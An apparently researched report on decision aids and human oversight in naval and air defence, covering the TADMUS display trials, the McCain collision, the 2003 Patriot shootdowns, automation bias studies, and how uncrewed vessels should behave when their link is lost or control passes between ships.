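- **Track profile.** A graph plots the selected contact's altitude against its distance from the ship and replays its history. It also marks how far the contact's weapons and the ship's own can reach. An officer can redraw the graph from another friendly ship's position to see whether that ship is the likelier target.
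- **Track summary.** An arrow beside the altitude shows whether the contact is climbing, level or descending. Officers using conventional displays had to work this out for themselves.
- **Response manager.** A timeline shows the planned actions for this kind of contact, when to take each one and which the crew has already taken.
- **Basis for assessment.** A list sets out the evidence for and against the current threat assessment, what is unknown and what the assessment assumes. If it assumes that an aircraft is armed, the officer might send a friendly aircraft to look.
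- **Priority buttons.** A row of buttons gives the main facts about the most urgent contacts. The buttons change places as priorities change, and an alert shows how long ago something happened instead of the clock time.

Eight experienced Navy teams tried an earlier version of the prototype in a simulator. Each team worked through four peacekeeping scenarios crowded with contacts whose intentions were unclear. The teams used only their normal displays in two scenarios and added the prototype in the other two. The researchers varied the order to balance the effects of practice.

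| Measure | Type | Result with the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified, judged against five independent experts | Performance | More at the early and middle checks; no clear difference at the late one |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | Performance | More |
| Contacts warned or illuminated with radar | Performance | No difference |
| Spoken messages passing on sensor data | Performance | Fewer |
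| Share of messages about critical contacts | Performance | Slightly larger, but not statistically significant |
| Questions about unclear orders, such as a wrong track number | Performance | Somewhat more common, but not statistically significant |
| Usefulness | Opinion | 5.97 out of 7 |
| Ease of use | Opinion | 4.16 out of 5 |

The earlier recognition of critical contacts is the most valuable result because it leaves the crew more choices. The lack of any gain in warnings is harder to interpret because several experts told the researchers that holding back a warning can be sensible when an officer understands the situation and sees no imminent threat. If they are right, counting warnings cannot establish whether the officers made better decisions.

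The extra questions about orders may even be a good sign. Officers with the prototype tended to refer to tracks more precisely, and Morrison and colleagues suggest that this encouraged their teams to ask when an order was ambiguous. Such a question is worth the delay if it stops two people from discussing different aircraft.

The experiment compared the old displays alone with the old displays plus the prototype, so it did not test whether the prototype could replace them. It also could not separate the effects of individual modules, such as the altitude arrow. The designers dropped one module, which used coloured squares to show how closely a contact matched a known type of threat, because the officers neither liked it nor used it as intended.

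Another weakness is the scoring of tactical actions. Experts used a modified version of a Navy team-performance index, and Johnston, Paris and Smith wrote in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (1999) that getting raters to agree on this index had been a major challenge. They redesigned it and improved the raters' training for the programme's last experiment.

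That experiment was to compare eight six-person teams using an ordinary simulator with eight that also had the TADMUS display and special training. All the teams would face four 30-minute air-defence scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. The comparison could show whether the display and training worked together, but could not separate their effects. Five earlier teams had used the display without the training, which gave the researchers a limited way to tell the effects apart.

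### From TADMUS to the Multi-Modal Watch Station

Display research continued with the Multi-Modal Watch Station, a console the Navy intended for future warships. *Human-computer interaction for alert warning and attention allocation systems* (Obermayer and Nugent, 2000) describes its flat screens, voice input and output, three-dimensional sound, stylus and gesture controls. The Navy expected smaller crews, with each operator supervising several automated jobs instead of working one piece of equipment. The designers therefore organised the console around tasks and reviewed research on alerts.

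Alerts matter more in this kind of work because an operator cannot watch every job at once. A sound that seems to come from the direction of a neglected contact could alert an operator who is looking at another screen, but the operator would have to hear it over the voice circuits. On *Vincennes*, the tactical information coordinator was already shouting to be heard, so another sound might have made things worse.

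### The Dahlgren laser study

The designers of the TADMUS prototype avoided recommending actions, but engineers at the Navy's Dahlgren laboratory later tested an aid that recommends them. It helps sailors operate a high-energy laser by showing the best point on a target to aim at and suggesting the next step. NAVSEA's *NSWC Dahlgren Division Engineers Develop Decision Aid for High Energy Laser* (2021) reports that 26 warfighters took part in a study of a simulated version, 10 in the laboratory and 16 remotely after the pandemic began.

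With the aid, participants responded to targets and neutralised them significantly faster, and they chose aimpoints more accurately. They also found the system more usable. Tyler Ferro, who led the work, said they were "far less stressed", but the announcement does not describe how the team measured stress. It also gives no times, error rates or scores, so the statistically significant time saving could be a fraction of a second or long enough to deal with another target.

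The study also doesn't show what happens when the advice is wrong. Ferro wanted to know how accurate an aid must be before sailors trust it, and how to keep them from depending on it if it fails. The team planned later tests with a wider range of accuracy and with unreasonable advice. Until then, the reported gains are evidence only about an aid that works reasonably well, and sailors might still rely too much on bad advice.

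The Navy has larger plans for such aids. *How the US Navy is creating the ‘nirvana of one combat system’* (Eckstein, 2023) describes an Integrated Combat System that would let a group of ships coordinate a course of action based on their positions and stocks of munitions. Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, the Navy's director of surface warfare, called decision aids the key to this change. An officer using the system would need to know which ship supplied each piece of data and how old it was.

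### USS *John S. McCain* and mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when people act on a mistaken belief about which mode a system is in or which station has control. It contributed to the collision between the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* and the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait on 21 August 2017, which killed ten sailors and injured 48. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the destroyer's steering had worked throughout, although the crew believed they had lost it.

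The crew of the USS John S McCain could steer the ship from five stations. The usual mode was computer-assisted manual, according to the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the official Singaporean investigation. At 04:36 the captain ordered a change to backup manual, which let any station take over the steering without permission from the station that had it.

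According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019), the captain chose backup manual mode in the belief that it provided more direct communication with the steering, and other captains had said they liked it in some situations. The mode removed the requirement for two people to act before control could move between stations, but its name probably added to its appeal, since "manual" suggests that a person has firmer control.

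Shortly before 05:20, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and manage the throttles at the same time, and ordered a second sailor, the lee helmsman, to take the throttles at the neighbouring station. Dividing the work was sensible, but the crew did it in one of the world's busiest waterways. Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision* quotes a record showing that at 05:20:39 control of the steering also moved to the lee helm, and the mode changed to computer-assisted manual.

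The helmsman's wheel no longer controlled the rudders. They had been 3 degrees to starboard to counter a current, but now moved to the centre, and the ship began to turn to port, toward the tanker. The helmsman reported a loss of steering. Pressing the large red button on the console would have returned control to the helm, but the helmsman thought it would send control to the station at the stern. According to Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a commentary on the Navy and NTSB reports, the officer of the deck, who was in charge of the watch, skipped that step because she believed the ship was still in backup manual.

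The throttles also caused confusion. The two were normally "ganged", so that moving one also moved the other, but the transfer had separated them. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the port propeller. It dropped to 44 revolutions a minute while the starboard one stayed at 87, which pushed the ship harder to port. The mismatch lasted more than a minute, and nobody noticed it even though displays of propeller speed were visible from almost anywhere on the bridge.

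At about 05:23, steering control moved between the bridge and the stern station several times in 26 seconds, and a sailor at the stern briefly turned the rudders hard to port. The bridge crew then regained control and turned to starboard, but too late. The tanker struck the destroyer three minutes and 19 seconds after the steering had changed stations.

The display was only part of the problem. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) gives the probable cause as poor Navy oversight, which led to weak training and procedures. The lee helmsman was on loan from a ship with a different system and had not slept the night before. The ship's written procedures did not explain how to move steering between stations, and the technical manual did not explain the "ganged" indicator on the screen. But according to the findings reprinted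 in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*, the touchscreen design also made the operators' errors more likely.

When the Navy surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to touchscreens. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw shipbuilding programmes, put the touchscreens in the category of "just because you can doesn't mean you should". USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports that the Navy planned to fit physical throttles to every destroyer with the touchscreen bridge system, starting in summer 2020. The Navy also wanted ships of the same class to share a common screen layout, so that a sailor who changed ships would find the heading in the same place.

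The work took years. Two crews trained on the new throttles and software in November 2022, according to Sullivan's *NSWCPD Hosts Steering & Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (2023). A DVIDS article of the same title reports that sailors from USS *Fitzgerald* trained in May 2023 on a new version of the bridge system that the Navy had not yet installed on their ship.

Physical throttles address the mismatched propellers because an operator can see or feel whether two levers are moving together, according to the NTSB report quoted in Naval Technology's *US Navy to replace touchscreens with mechanical controls*. Levers do not show which station has the steering, so the NTSB also recommended that crews use computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, and that the Navy write down the transfer procedure and make sailors prove they can perform it. A message at the helm,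 such as "Steering is now at the lee helm", would also have given the helmsman a reason to doubt that the steering had failed.

### Showing reasoning and uncertainty

The bridge crew needed to know what the system was doing. People using a decision aid also need to know why it recommends something and how likely it is to be right. This information takes time to read, and experiments so far show more about whether people like having it than about how much it helps.

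Officers in the TADMUS experiment said the evidence list helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to use it. They also rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral craft. But they spent more time on the graph, summary and timeline, and found the mainly written modules harder to use. Morrison and colleagues thought the list would be especially valuable to less experienced officers, but they could not test this because they studied expert teams.

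More recent trials also suggest that the form of an explanation matters. Experts had trouble comparing the scores in the Dutch IMMENS demonstrator. Some Intelligent Ship operators could not tell whether an agent was still calculating, and a short status message might have been more useful to them than a full account of its reasoning.

The share of an officer's time that an explanation takes up depends on the contact. By the earlier calculation, an officer judging six aircraft at an airliner's speed has about 26 to 33 seconds for each, and reading a ten-second explanation would take roughly a third of that. A single contact approaching at 20 miles a minute from 29 miles away takes 42 seconds to reach 15 miles, the last safe point for launching at that speed. Delays take up 32 of those seconds, so reading the explanation would use the remaining ten. An explanation may still save time if it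 spares the officer a search through several screens, so experiments need to time the whole decision.

Workload should be measured separately from speed, because an officer can keep up the same speed by working harder. For the last TADMUS experiment, Johnston and colleagues planned to combine a workload questionnaire with eye tracking. Pupil width would give an estimate of the TAO's mental effort, and gaze direction would show which part of the display the TAO was using at the time. Together, these measures could show whether an explanation was helping at a critical moment or merely attracting attention.

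Uncertainty is also difficult to show well. Suppose an aid displays "hostile, 80%". An officer needs to know what makes up the other 20%, because an airliner and a friendly fighter call for different checks. About 80 of every 100 contacts given this rating should also turn out to be hostile. Even a previously accurate figure can mislead if it depends on a sensor that has since failed. On a ship with *Gettysburg*'s IFF fault, software might treat a missing reply as evidence that a friendly jet was hostile and show more confidence than the data justified.

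The Dahlgren team planned later experiments on several of these questions: whether to show the aid's confidence, whether to offer one suggestion or several, and whether to give operators a faster way to accept advice when confidence is high. The faster method needs particularly careful testing because it would reduce the time for checking advice whenever the aid reports high confidence, and that confidence may be wrong.

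### One contact, before and after

Suppose an airliner is 22 miles from a warship and approaching at 6 miles a minute, but the crew do not know it is an airliner.

In a system like those of 1988, the large screen marks an aircraft as an assumed enemy and shows its course and speed. Its altitude, 9,000 feet, is in a text display on another console. To tell whether the aircraft is climbing, an officer must compare that number with an earlier one from memory. Someone has reported a military IFF code, but the screen does not show when the code arrived or which equipment received it.

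A redesigned display keeps one line about the aircraft on the large screen: "Unknown. 22 miles, closing. 9,000 feet, climbing. 88 seconds to decide." The last figure assumes the ship must launch by the time the aircraft is 10 miles away. The aircraft will cover the 12 miles to that point in 120 seconds, and the system subtracts the 32 seconds of delays used in the earlier examples. A small graph beside the line shows a steady climb from 3,000 feet over the past three minutes.

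If the officer touches the line, the display shows the evidence. The main IFF equipment received a civil code four seconds ago, and the aircraft is inside an airway. A separate unit picked up the military code 90 seconds ago, but it was set to listen at 40 miles when the aircraft was already at 31, so the display marks the code as "possibly another aircraft". It also shows that the original "assumed enemy" label came from a standing instruction, not from anything the aircraft did.

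A strip along the bottom of the screen describes the ship's own equipment: "Military IFF may be faulty: two of five friendly jets not answering. Firing requires the captain's approval. Radio warning in 20 seconds." A button marked "Hold warning" is always in the same corner. When the officer presses it, the strip changes to "Warning held by TAO" so everyone else knows the ship has not sent the warning.

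By the same calculation, a missile 20 miles away and closing at 20 miles a minute leaves no time for judgement. The display would omit the evidence list and show only what the system is about to do and the control that stops it.

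## Making human review able to catch machine errors

Even with the right evidence on the display, an officer still has to notice that the machine is wrong and stop it in time. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) reserve the term "positive human control" for firing decisions that people reach through conscious problem-solving, so an operator who simply accepts the system's recommendation does not have it. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, has worked with the Patriot air-defence system over more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he recalls officials asserting that they had positive control when they had little more than "a warm body" at the console.

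### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to reach a judgement, and a calculation like the earlier one for Iran Air 655 can estimate that time. They need information from a source other than the machine's, and enough competence to interpret it. They also need real alternatives. If the console offers only "fire" and "cancel", an officer who wants to make one more radio call can't select that option.

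The reviewer must have the authority to refuse and know that the captain will support a reasonable refusal. The refusal must also reach the weapon in time. During the *Gettysburg* engagement, people called for the ship to stop shooting, but their calls had no effect.

If one of these conditions is missing, the others may be of little use. A skilled officer with a separate radar picture and plenty of time can still do nothing about a mistake if the stop button does not work.

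### When the reviewer relies on the same data

The value of a review depends on how many of the machine's errors the reviewer catches:

*Errors that get through = machine's error rate × (1 − share of errors the reviewer catches)*

Suppose a machine labels 1,000 contacts and gets 20 wrong, an error rate of 2%. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors corrects 16 and misses 4, so 0.4% of the contacts keep a wrong label. Now suppose the reviewer relies on the same faulty identification data as the machine, and so catches only 10% of the errors. That leaves 18 wrong labels, or 1.8%, which is hardly better than having no reviewer.

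In practice, some errors would come from shared data and others from the software alone. If there were ten of each, the reviewer would miss nine of the shared-data errors and two of the software errors, and 1.1% of the contacts would keep a wrong label. An exercise that tested the crew only with software errors would show a catch rate of 80%, but the rate at sea would be 45%.

Reviewers also reject correct labels. If this reviewer wrongly rejected 5% of the 980 correct labels, they would add 49 mistakes while correcting 16. The review might still be worthwhile if a rejection only led to a second check, but not if it left the ship open to attack.

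### When hostile contacts are rare

Even when software is accurate, most of the contacts it labels "hostile" can be harmless. Suppose it correctly labels 98% of hostile contacts and 98% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 contacts.

| How common hostile contacts are | Hostile contacts labelled "hostile" | Harmless contacts labelled "hostile" | Share of "hostile" labels that are right |
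|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 980 | 180 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 98 | 198 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 10 | About 200 | 5% |

The software is equally accurate in all three rows, but in the last row harmless contacts are so numerous that the 2% it mislabels far outnumber the real attackers. An officer who knows only that the software is "98% accurate" might believe a label that has a 5% chance of being right.

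A second sensor would help a great deal if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. With the same accuracy, it would flag nearly all of the 10 attackers but only 4 of the 200 harmless contacts, so about 70% of the contacts that both sensors flagged would be hostile. If the second sensor used the same faulty data, it would repeat most of the first sensor's mistakes and the figure would stay near 5%.

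The right base rate is the proportion of hostile aircraft among contacts like the one on the screen. Very few aircraft near a ship may be hostile, but the proportion could be much higher among those flying fast and low toward it. The crew has to estimate this proportion from intelligence and experience, and *Vincennes* shows how expecting an attack can push the estimate too high.

### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

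Patriot crews faced a severe version of this problem during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, compared with some 41,000 coalition flights.

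About 60 Patriot units were deployed, so they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such observations and the system mistook one in 200,000 for a missile, crews would have seen ten false missiles, compared with the nine real ones they engaged.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait had just begun to descend. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, got no reply and fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

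The IFF check added little, because the lack of a reply was already one of the computer's criteria for identifying a missile. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), concluded that the jet's IFF had a fault its aircrew did not know about, most likely a loss of power. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the jet.

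The crew had followed the rules of engagement, but the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world instead of the threat from Iraq, and were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The Army had also trained crews to fire early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

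After this, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Then electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile on the screen. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

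The standby setting gave people a veto, but an order to prepare was enough to remove it. A safer design would have separate controls for readying a launcher and allowing it to fire.

The Defense Science Board found that operators were "trained to trust the system's software". It considered this suitable for a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it called for operators to have more control. It also blamed poor IFF performance, which exercises had revealed before the war, and weak data links between air-defence systems.

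Hawley traces the problem to the 1970s. Patriot's designers took the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no airliners or friendly jets to misidentify. The automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. After Patriot's use in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army grew more confident in the automatic mode and reduced its crews' training and experience.

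Hawley had warned against this in a 1992 paper, which the Army's research laboratory published after the shootdowns as *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). Hawley had a stake in this explanation because the Army had ignored his advice, but the American panel and the British inquiry also criticised the way crews learned to trust the system. An Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley disagreed because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

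### How reviewers fail

The Tornado's crew died partly because of automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish two forms of it: a person may follow wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did, or fail to act because the machine has given no alert. They cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. One likely reason is that people seldom find a mistake when they check a very reliable machine, so they stop checking.

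People can also distrust a machine that is right. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" when someone prefers their own judgement despite evidence that the algorithm does better. Kahn and colleagues cite *Vincennes* as an example, writing that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its answer. The 1988 investigation supports only part of this account. The crew did overlook good data, but the system also labelled the aircraft "assumed hostile", so they had no correct identification to reject.

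Reviewers can also lose vigilance even when they trust the machine exactly as much as they should. The general who asked Hawley to study the Patriot shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Fatigue at sea makes this worse. Babick notes in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* that a destroyer's watchstanders often work six hours on and six hours off for weeks. A tired officer who has approved 200 correct labels may not look closely at the next one.

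Over a longer period, operators lose skills they rarely use. The psychologist Gary Klein argues, as Hawley and colleagues report, that automation can also stop people from acquiring those skills. If software filters the data, experienced operators cannot find the cues they used to rely on, and new operators never learn which cues matter. A navy could then have competent reviewers for the first few years of a new system, but fewer as the older crews retire.

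### What experiments have found

How often a crew uses an automated aid is a poor measure of whether they accept its advice without thinking. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues (2010) gave participants software for matching missiles to missions. Under time pressure, participants used the automation significantly more often, but the researchers found no significant change in their problem-solving strategies.

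*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, drawn from the general public rather than the military. Each participant learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones and practised five times with feedback. They then saw ten more aircraft, partly or wholly obscured, for seven or ten seconds each. After answering, they usually received advice, which could be right or wrong, from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

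Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study switched their answers 23% of the time. Holding other factors constant, people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching after advice from the algorithm, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to the algorithm among beginners, over-reliance among people who know a little about AI, and better judgement among those who know more.

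The switching rate alone cannot establish this, because changing a wrong answer to a right one is good use of an aid. The accuracy data are more useful. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that improved the answer rather than made it worse rose with their background in AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 similar members of the public from the earlier experiment and concluded that the cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. The difference may come from military training, but it may also come from the rapid change in AI during the 23 months or more between the two tests. The cadets were also volunteers on a single course, and most had not yet commanded anyone in combat.

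The largest of these studies of military personnel found that they trusted AI too little. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a replica of an AI targeting system in military use and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the AI's advice reduced the aversion.

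A Carnegie Endowment (2026) article, which appears to describe the same work, adds that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. More detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias but warned against concluding too much from one study.

These results are evidence against the claim that soldiers always defer to machines. However, people's willingness to approve strikes doesn't show how well they can spot bad ones. If the human officers' information was more reliable, participants were right to prefer it. An explanation that makes people approve more strikes helps only if the extra strikes are sound, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong recommendation could do harm.

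The experiments also left out much of what the Patriot crews faced. Participants judged aircraft or strikes on a screen, but they had not sat through a long, dull watch, and no missile appeared to be heading for them. None of these studies measured what share of a real system's errors a trained crew catches, so the 80% and 10% in the earlier calculation are still guesses.

### Comparing the remedies

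Training with deliberate faults has the broadest support among the remedies for poor review. Instructors make the software give a wrong label or hide a sensor failure without warning the crew, then explain what the crew missed. The Defense Science Board recommended "unbriefed surprises" of this kind for Patriot crews. Hawley and colleagues cite research by Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder showing that people can manage imperfect automation if they know in advance how and why it fails. Below about 75% reliability, though, the automation was worse than having none.

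Experience with Patriot also shows the limits of this training. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Crews that learn to recognise past faults can still miss new ones, so instructors need to keep changing the faults they use.

The necessary judgement also takes time to develop. In 2006, Hawley and colleagues estimated that a US Army officer could qualify to control a Patriot battery's engagements after about eight months of training and practice. An Israeli officer needed at least 31 months, and an American air traffic controller 28 to 40. These figures suggest that the US Army was asking a lot of crews with relatively little training, though they do not prove that longer training prevents mistaken shootdowns. Training also cannot make up for every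 design fault. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) found from aviation cases that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

A second reviewer is most useful if they have different data from the first. In the earlier example, the first reviewer let 4 errors in 1,000 through. A second reviewer with the same skill and unrelated blind spots would catch 80% of those, leaving fewer than one. But if both reviewers looked at the same faulty IFF data, 18 errors would remain after the first review. The second reviewer would catch at most two of them, and probably fewer because the first had already found the easy ones.

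The evidence for adding a second reviewer comes from accidents and calculations more than from trials. The British inquiry believed that a better link to other units would have helped the Patriot crew. The captain of the frigate *Sides* was in effect a second reviewer for *Vincennes* and reached the right answer, but did not pass it on. A second reviewer therefore needs an explicit duty to report disagreement, even to a ship with better equipment.

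Practice without the aid should preserve the skills that reviewers need. Horowitz and Kahn found that participants who identified every practice aircraft correctly later changed their answers in response to the algorithm 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. The skilled group also followed advice from a well-tested algorithm about 20% of the time and from a less tested one 16% of the time, while the least skilled hardly distinguished between the two. People who were already good at the task may have been more careful, so this does not prove that practice caused the difference. The results are still a good reason to have operators identify contacts by themselves for part of each exercise, which would also prepare them for a failure of the aid.

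Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Horowitz and Kahn's participants did this, as did the West Point cadets, and most kept their first answer. But everyone in these experiments judged first, so the results do not show whether this order catches more errors than seeing the advice from the start. Judging first could also make a wrong judgement harder to correct, since the air-defence personnel in Liebhaber and Feher's studies kept their first hypothesis when a cue did not fit. The method suits decisions with minutes to spare. If the two answers differ, reviewers should check further instead of automatically accepting either one.

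Pauses have the least experimental support here, although the Tornado case shows how one could work. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, recommend making operators give active consent, question the machine's proposal and consider what else might happen, except when there is almost no time. If every radio warning required this, officers would soon click through the steps without thinking. A pause is more likely to keep their attention if it comes only before a decision that could kill people and requires them to check something specific, such as whether the contact's height has changed in the past ten seconds.

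### When delay can kill

Pausing also gives a real attacker more time. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or deaths. Hawley criticises automatic mode but accepts that people could not cope with many missiles arriving together. An operator who distrusts the system and checks each missile may let some through.

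The response to the F-18 shootdown went too far in this direction. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested.

Whether a pause before firing saves lives depends largely on how many of the contacts labeled "hostile" are real attackers. Suppose the pause prevents 80% of mistaken shots but allows 10% of real attackers to score a hit that an immediate shot would have prevented. In quiet waters, 100 "hostile" labels might include 5 attackers and 95 harmless contacts. The pause would then prevent 76 mistaken shots and allow one extra hit in every 200 labels. In a mass attack with 95 attackers and 5 harmless contacts, it would prevent 4 mistaken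 shots and allow 9 or 10 extra hits. A commander could reasonably require the pause in quiet waters and drop it during a mass attack.

The first missile of a surprise attack arrives in waters that seem quiet, so a pause for human review should have a fixed limit, based on the time left before the last safe decision point. The commander should decide beforehand what happens when the pause runs out.

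The fastest missiles will leave no time for a pause, so people have to do their checking before the mission. In 2003, someone could have compared Patriot's broad criteria with the missiles Iraq actually had and the path friendly jets would follow as they descended toward Kuwait.

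## Directing uncrewed vessels when contact is lost

When an uncrewed vessel loses its radio link, its commander may have plenty of time to decide but cannot send the decision. People therefore have to settle beforehand what the vessel may do, as they do when a fast missile would leave the commander no time to decide. Tim McGeehan argues in *Unmanned Mission Command* that naval commanders have grown used to constant connections and detailed control. Because links may fail in a war, McGeehan wants commanders to be ready to give "all subordinates, human and machine, wide latitude". A vessel with that latitude may keep following outdated rules, as the convoy patrol did with its new escort, so it needs limits on tasks, area and time like those in the convoy order.

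The vessel's software often cannot determine why the link has failed, because a storm, a broken antenna, jamming and the sinking of the controlling ship can all have the same effect. Panter adds in *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context* that an ordinary fault is harder to tell from a cyberattack when nobody is aboard to inspect the equipment. A plan for lost contact should therefore depend on how long contact has been lost rather than on the cause.

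### Four choices when the link fails

The vessel can stop, return, continue a limited task or pass to another controller. The best choice depends on what it was doing.

| Choice | Navigation | Surveillance | Use of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Suits open water; dangerous in a shipping lane | Keeps the vessel near its post, but a moving contact gets away | Holding fire is easy to predict and prevents a mistaken shot |
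| Return | Brings the vessel back toward radio range, if the meeting point is still right | Saves the recordings but gives up the watch | Takes the weapon away from people it might hit by mistake |
| Continue a limited task | Suits a long passage if the vessel can avoid collisions by itself | Recording from a permitted area does little harm, and the data keep some value | Nobody can correct a wrong identification |
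| Pass to another controller | Restores human judgement, if someone else can reach the vessel | Lets someone keep following the contact | The new controller needs permission to fire as well as control of the vessel |

Some vessels can already continue a passage alone. Leidos, which built the US Navy's prototypes Sea Hunter and Seahawk, says Sea Hunter operated autonomously for more than 2,000 nautical miles between Hawaii and California in 2026. The company's press release, *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (Seapower Magazine, 2026), also lists collision avoidance, automatic avoidance of restricted areas and the ability to follow a route without GPS. It does not report how often people had to intervene.

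The safest rule for the use of force is that permission to fire ends when contact is lost. The main objection is that an opponent could then disarm a vessel by interfering with its link. That may be acceptable if the vessel is guarding only itself, but not if it is protecting a crewed ship. A commander might therefore keep the convoy order's exception for a missile close to the ships. But the link that carries orders may also carry the positions of friendly aircraft. Once those positions are several minutes old, the vessel could repeat *Gettysburg*'s mistake, so the exception should end when the position data is out of date.

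Other people also have to interpret what the vessel does. Panter points out that an adversary may be unable to tell whether anyone can recall it. If a boat that has lost contact keeps heading toward a foreign coastguard ship, the ship's captain may assume that somebody ordered it to. The captain is less likely to misread the boat if it turns away.

A commander can combine the choices in a timetable. One of the convoy's boats might try a second radio after 30 seconds without a message, stop following other vessels after two minutes, and head for a meeting point after 20 minutes. After half an hour of silence, a boat capable of 20 knots could be anywhere within 10 nautical miles of its last known position, but if it is following the timetable, the commander knows roughly where to look for it.

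### Handing over control

Suppose the frigate leading the convoy, Frigate A, gives one of its boats to Frigate B, which is staying behind to guard the merchant ship with the failed engine. Both captains have agreed to the transfer. A safe handover could go as follows:

1. A's operator offers control. B's operator checks that B can both send messages to the boat and receive them from it.
2. A's operator passes on the boat's position, course, fuel and faults, the vessels nearby, its task and limits, any order it is still carrying out, and its plan for lost contact.
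3. B's operator repeats the task, the limits and the plan, then accepts. A still has authority.
4. A's operator orders the boat to change controllers. Its software replaces the single name in its control record and announces to both ships, "Controller 8: Frigate B." Authority moves at this moment.
5. B's operator sends a harmless order, such as a request for a status report. A's console locks its steering controls and shows that B has the boat.

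The operators should change the boat's meeting point for lost contact before step 4. If that point is still beside Frigate A, which may by now be 20 miles ahead, a broken link would send the boat away from the ship it is supposed to guard.

A message can also go missing during the handover. If the boat's announcement reaches B but not A, A's operator may believe that A still has control. Requiring an acknowledgement doesn't solve this, because the acknowledgement can go missing too. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, and have proved that no fixed number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree. The boat therefore has to use its own record of which ship has control. Every order carries its controller's number, so if A sends an order marked 7 after the change to 8, the boat rejects it and tells both ships why.

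This rule also settles conflicting orders, except that any authorised ship should be able to order the boat to hold fire. The exception does not cover stopping the engines, which could leave the boat in front of a tanker. If B's operator does not accept control within an agreed time, A keeps it. If neither ship answers, the boat starts its timetable for lost contact.

The US Navy has practised handing over control of an uncrewed vessel during an Atlantic crossing. Control passed between numbered fleets, the Navy's regional commands, at least twice a day, according to NIWC Atlantic, a Navy engineering centre. An official called each transfer "essentially a change of command, and ownership, and oversight". Frequent handovers keep the vessel under a team that is awake and responsible for that part of the ocean, but each one could also cause confusion.

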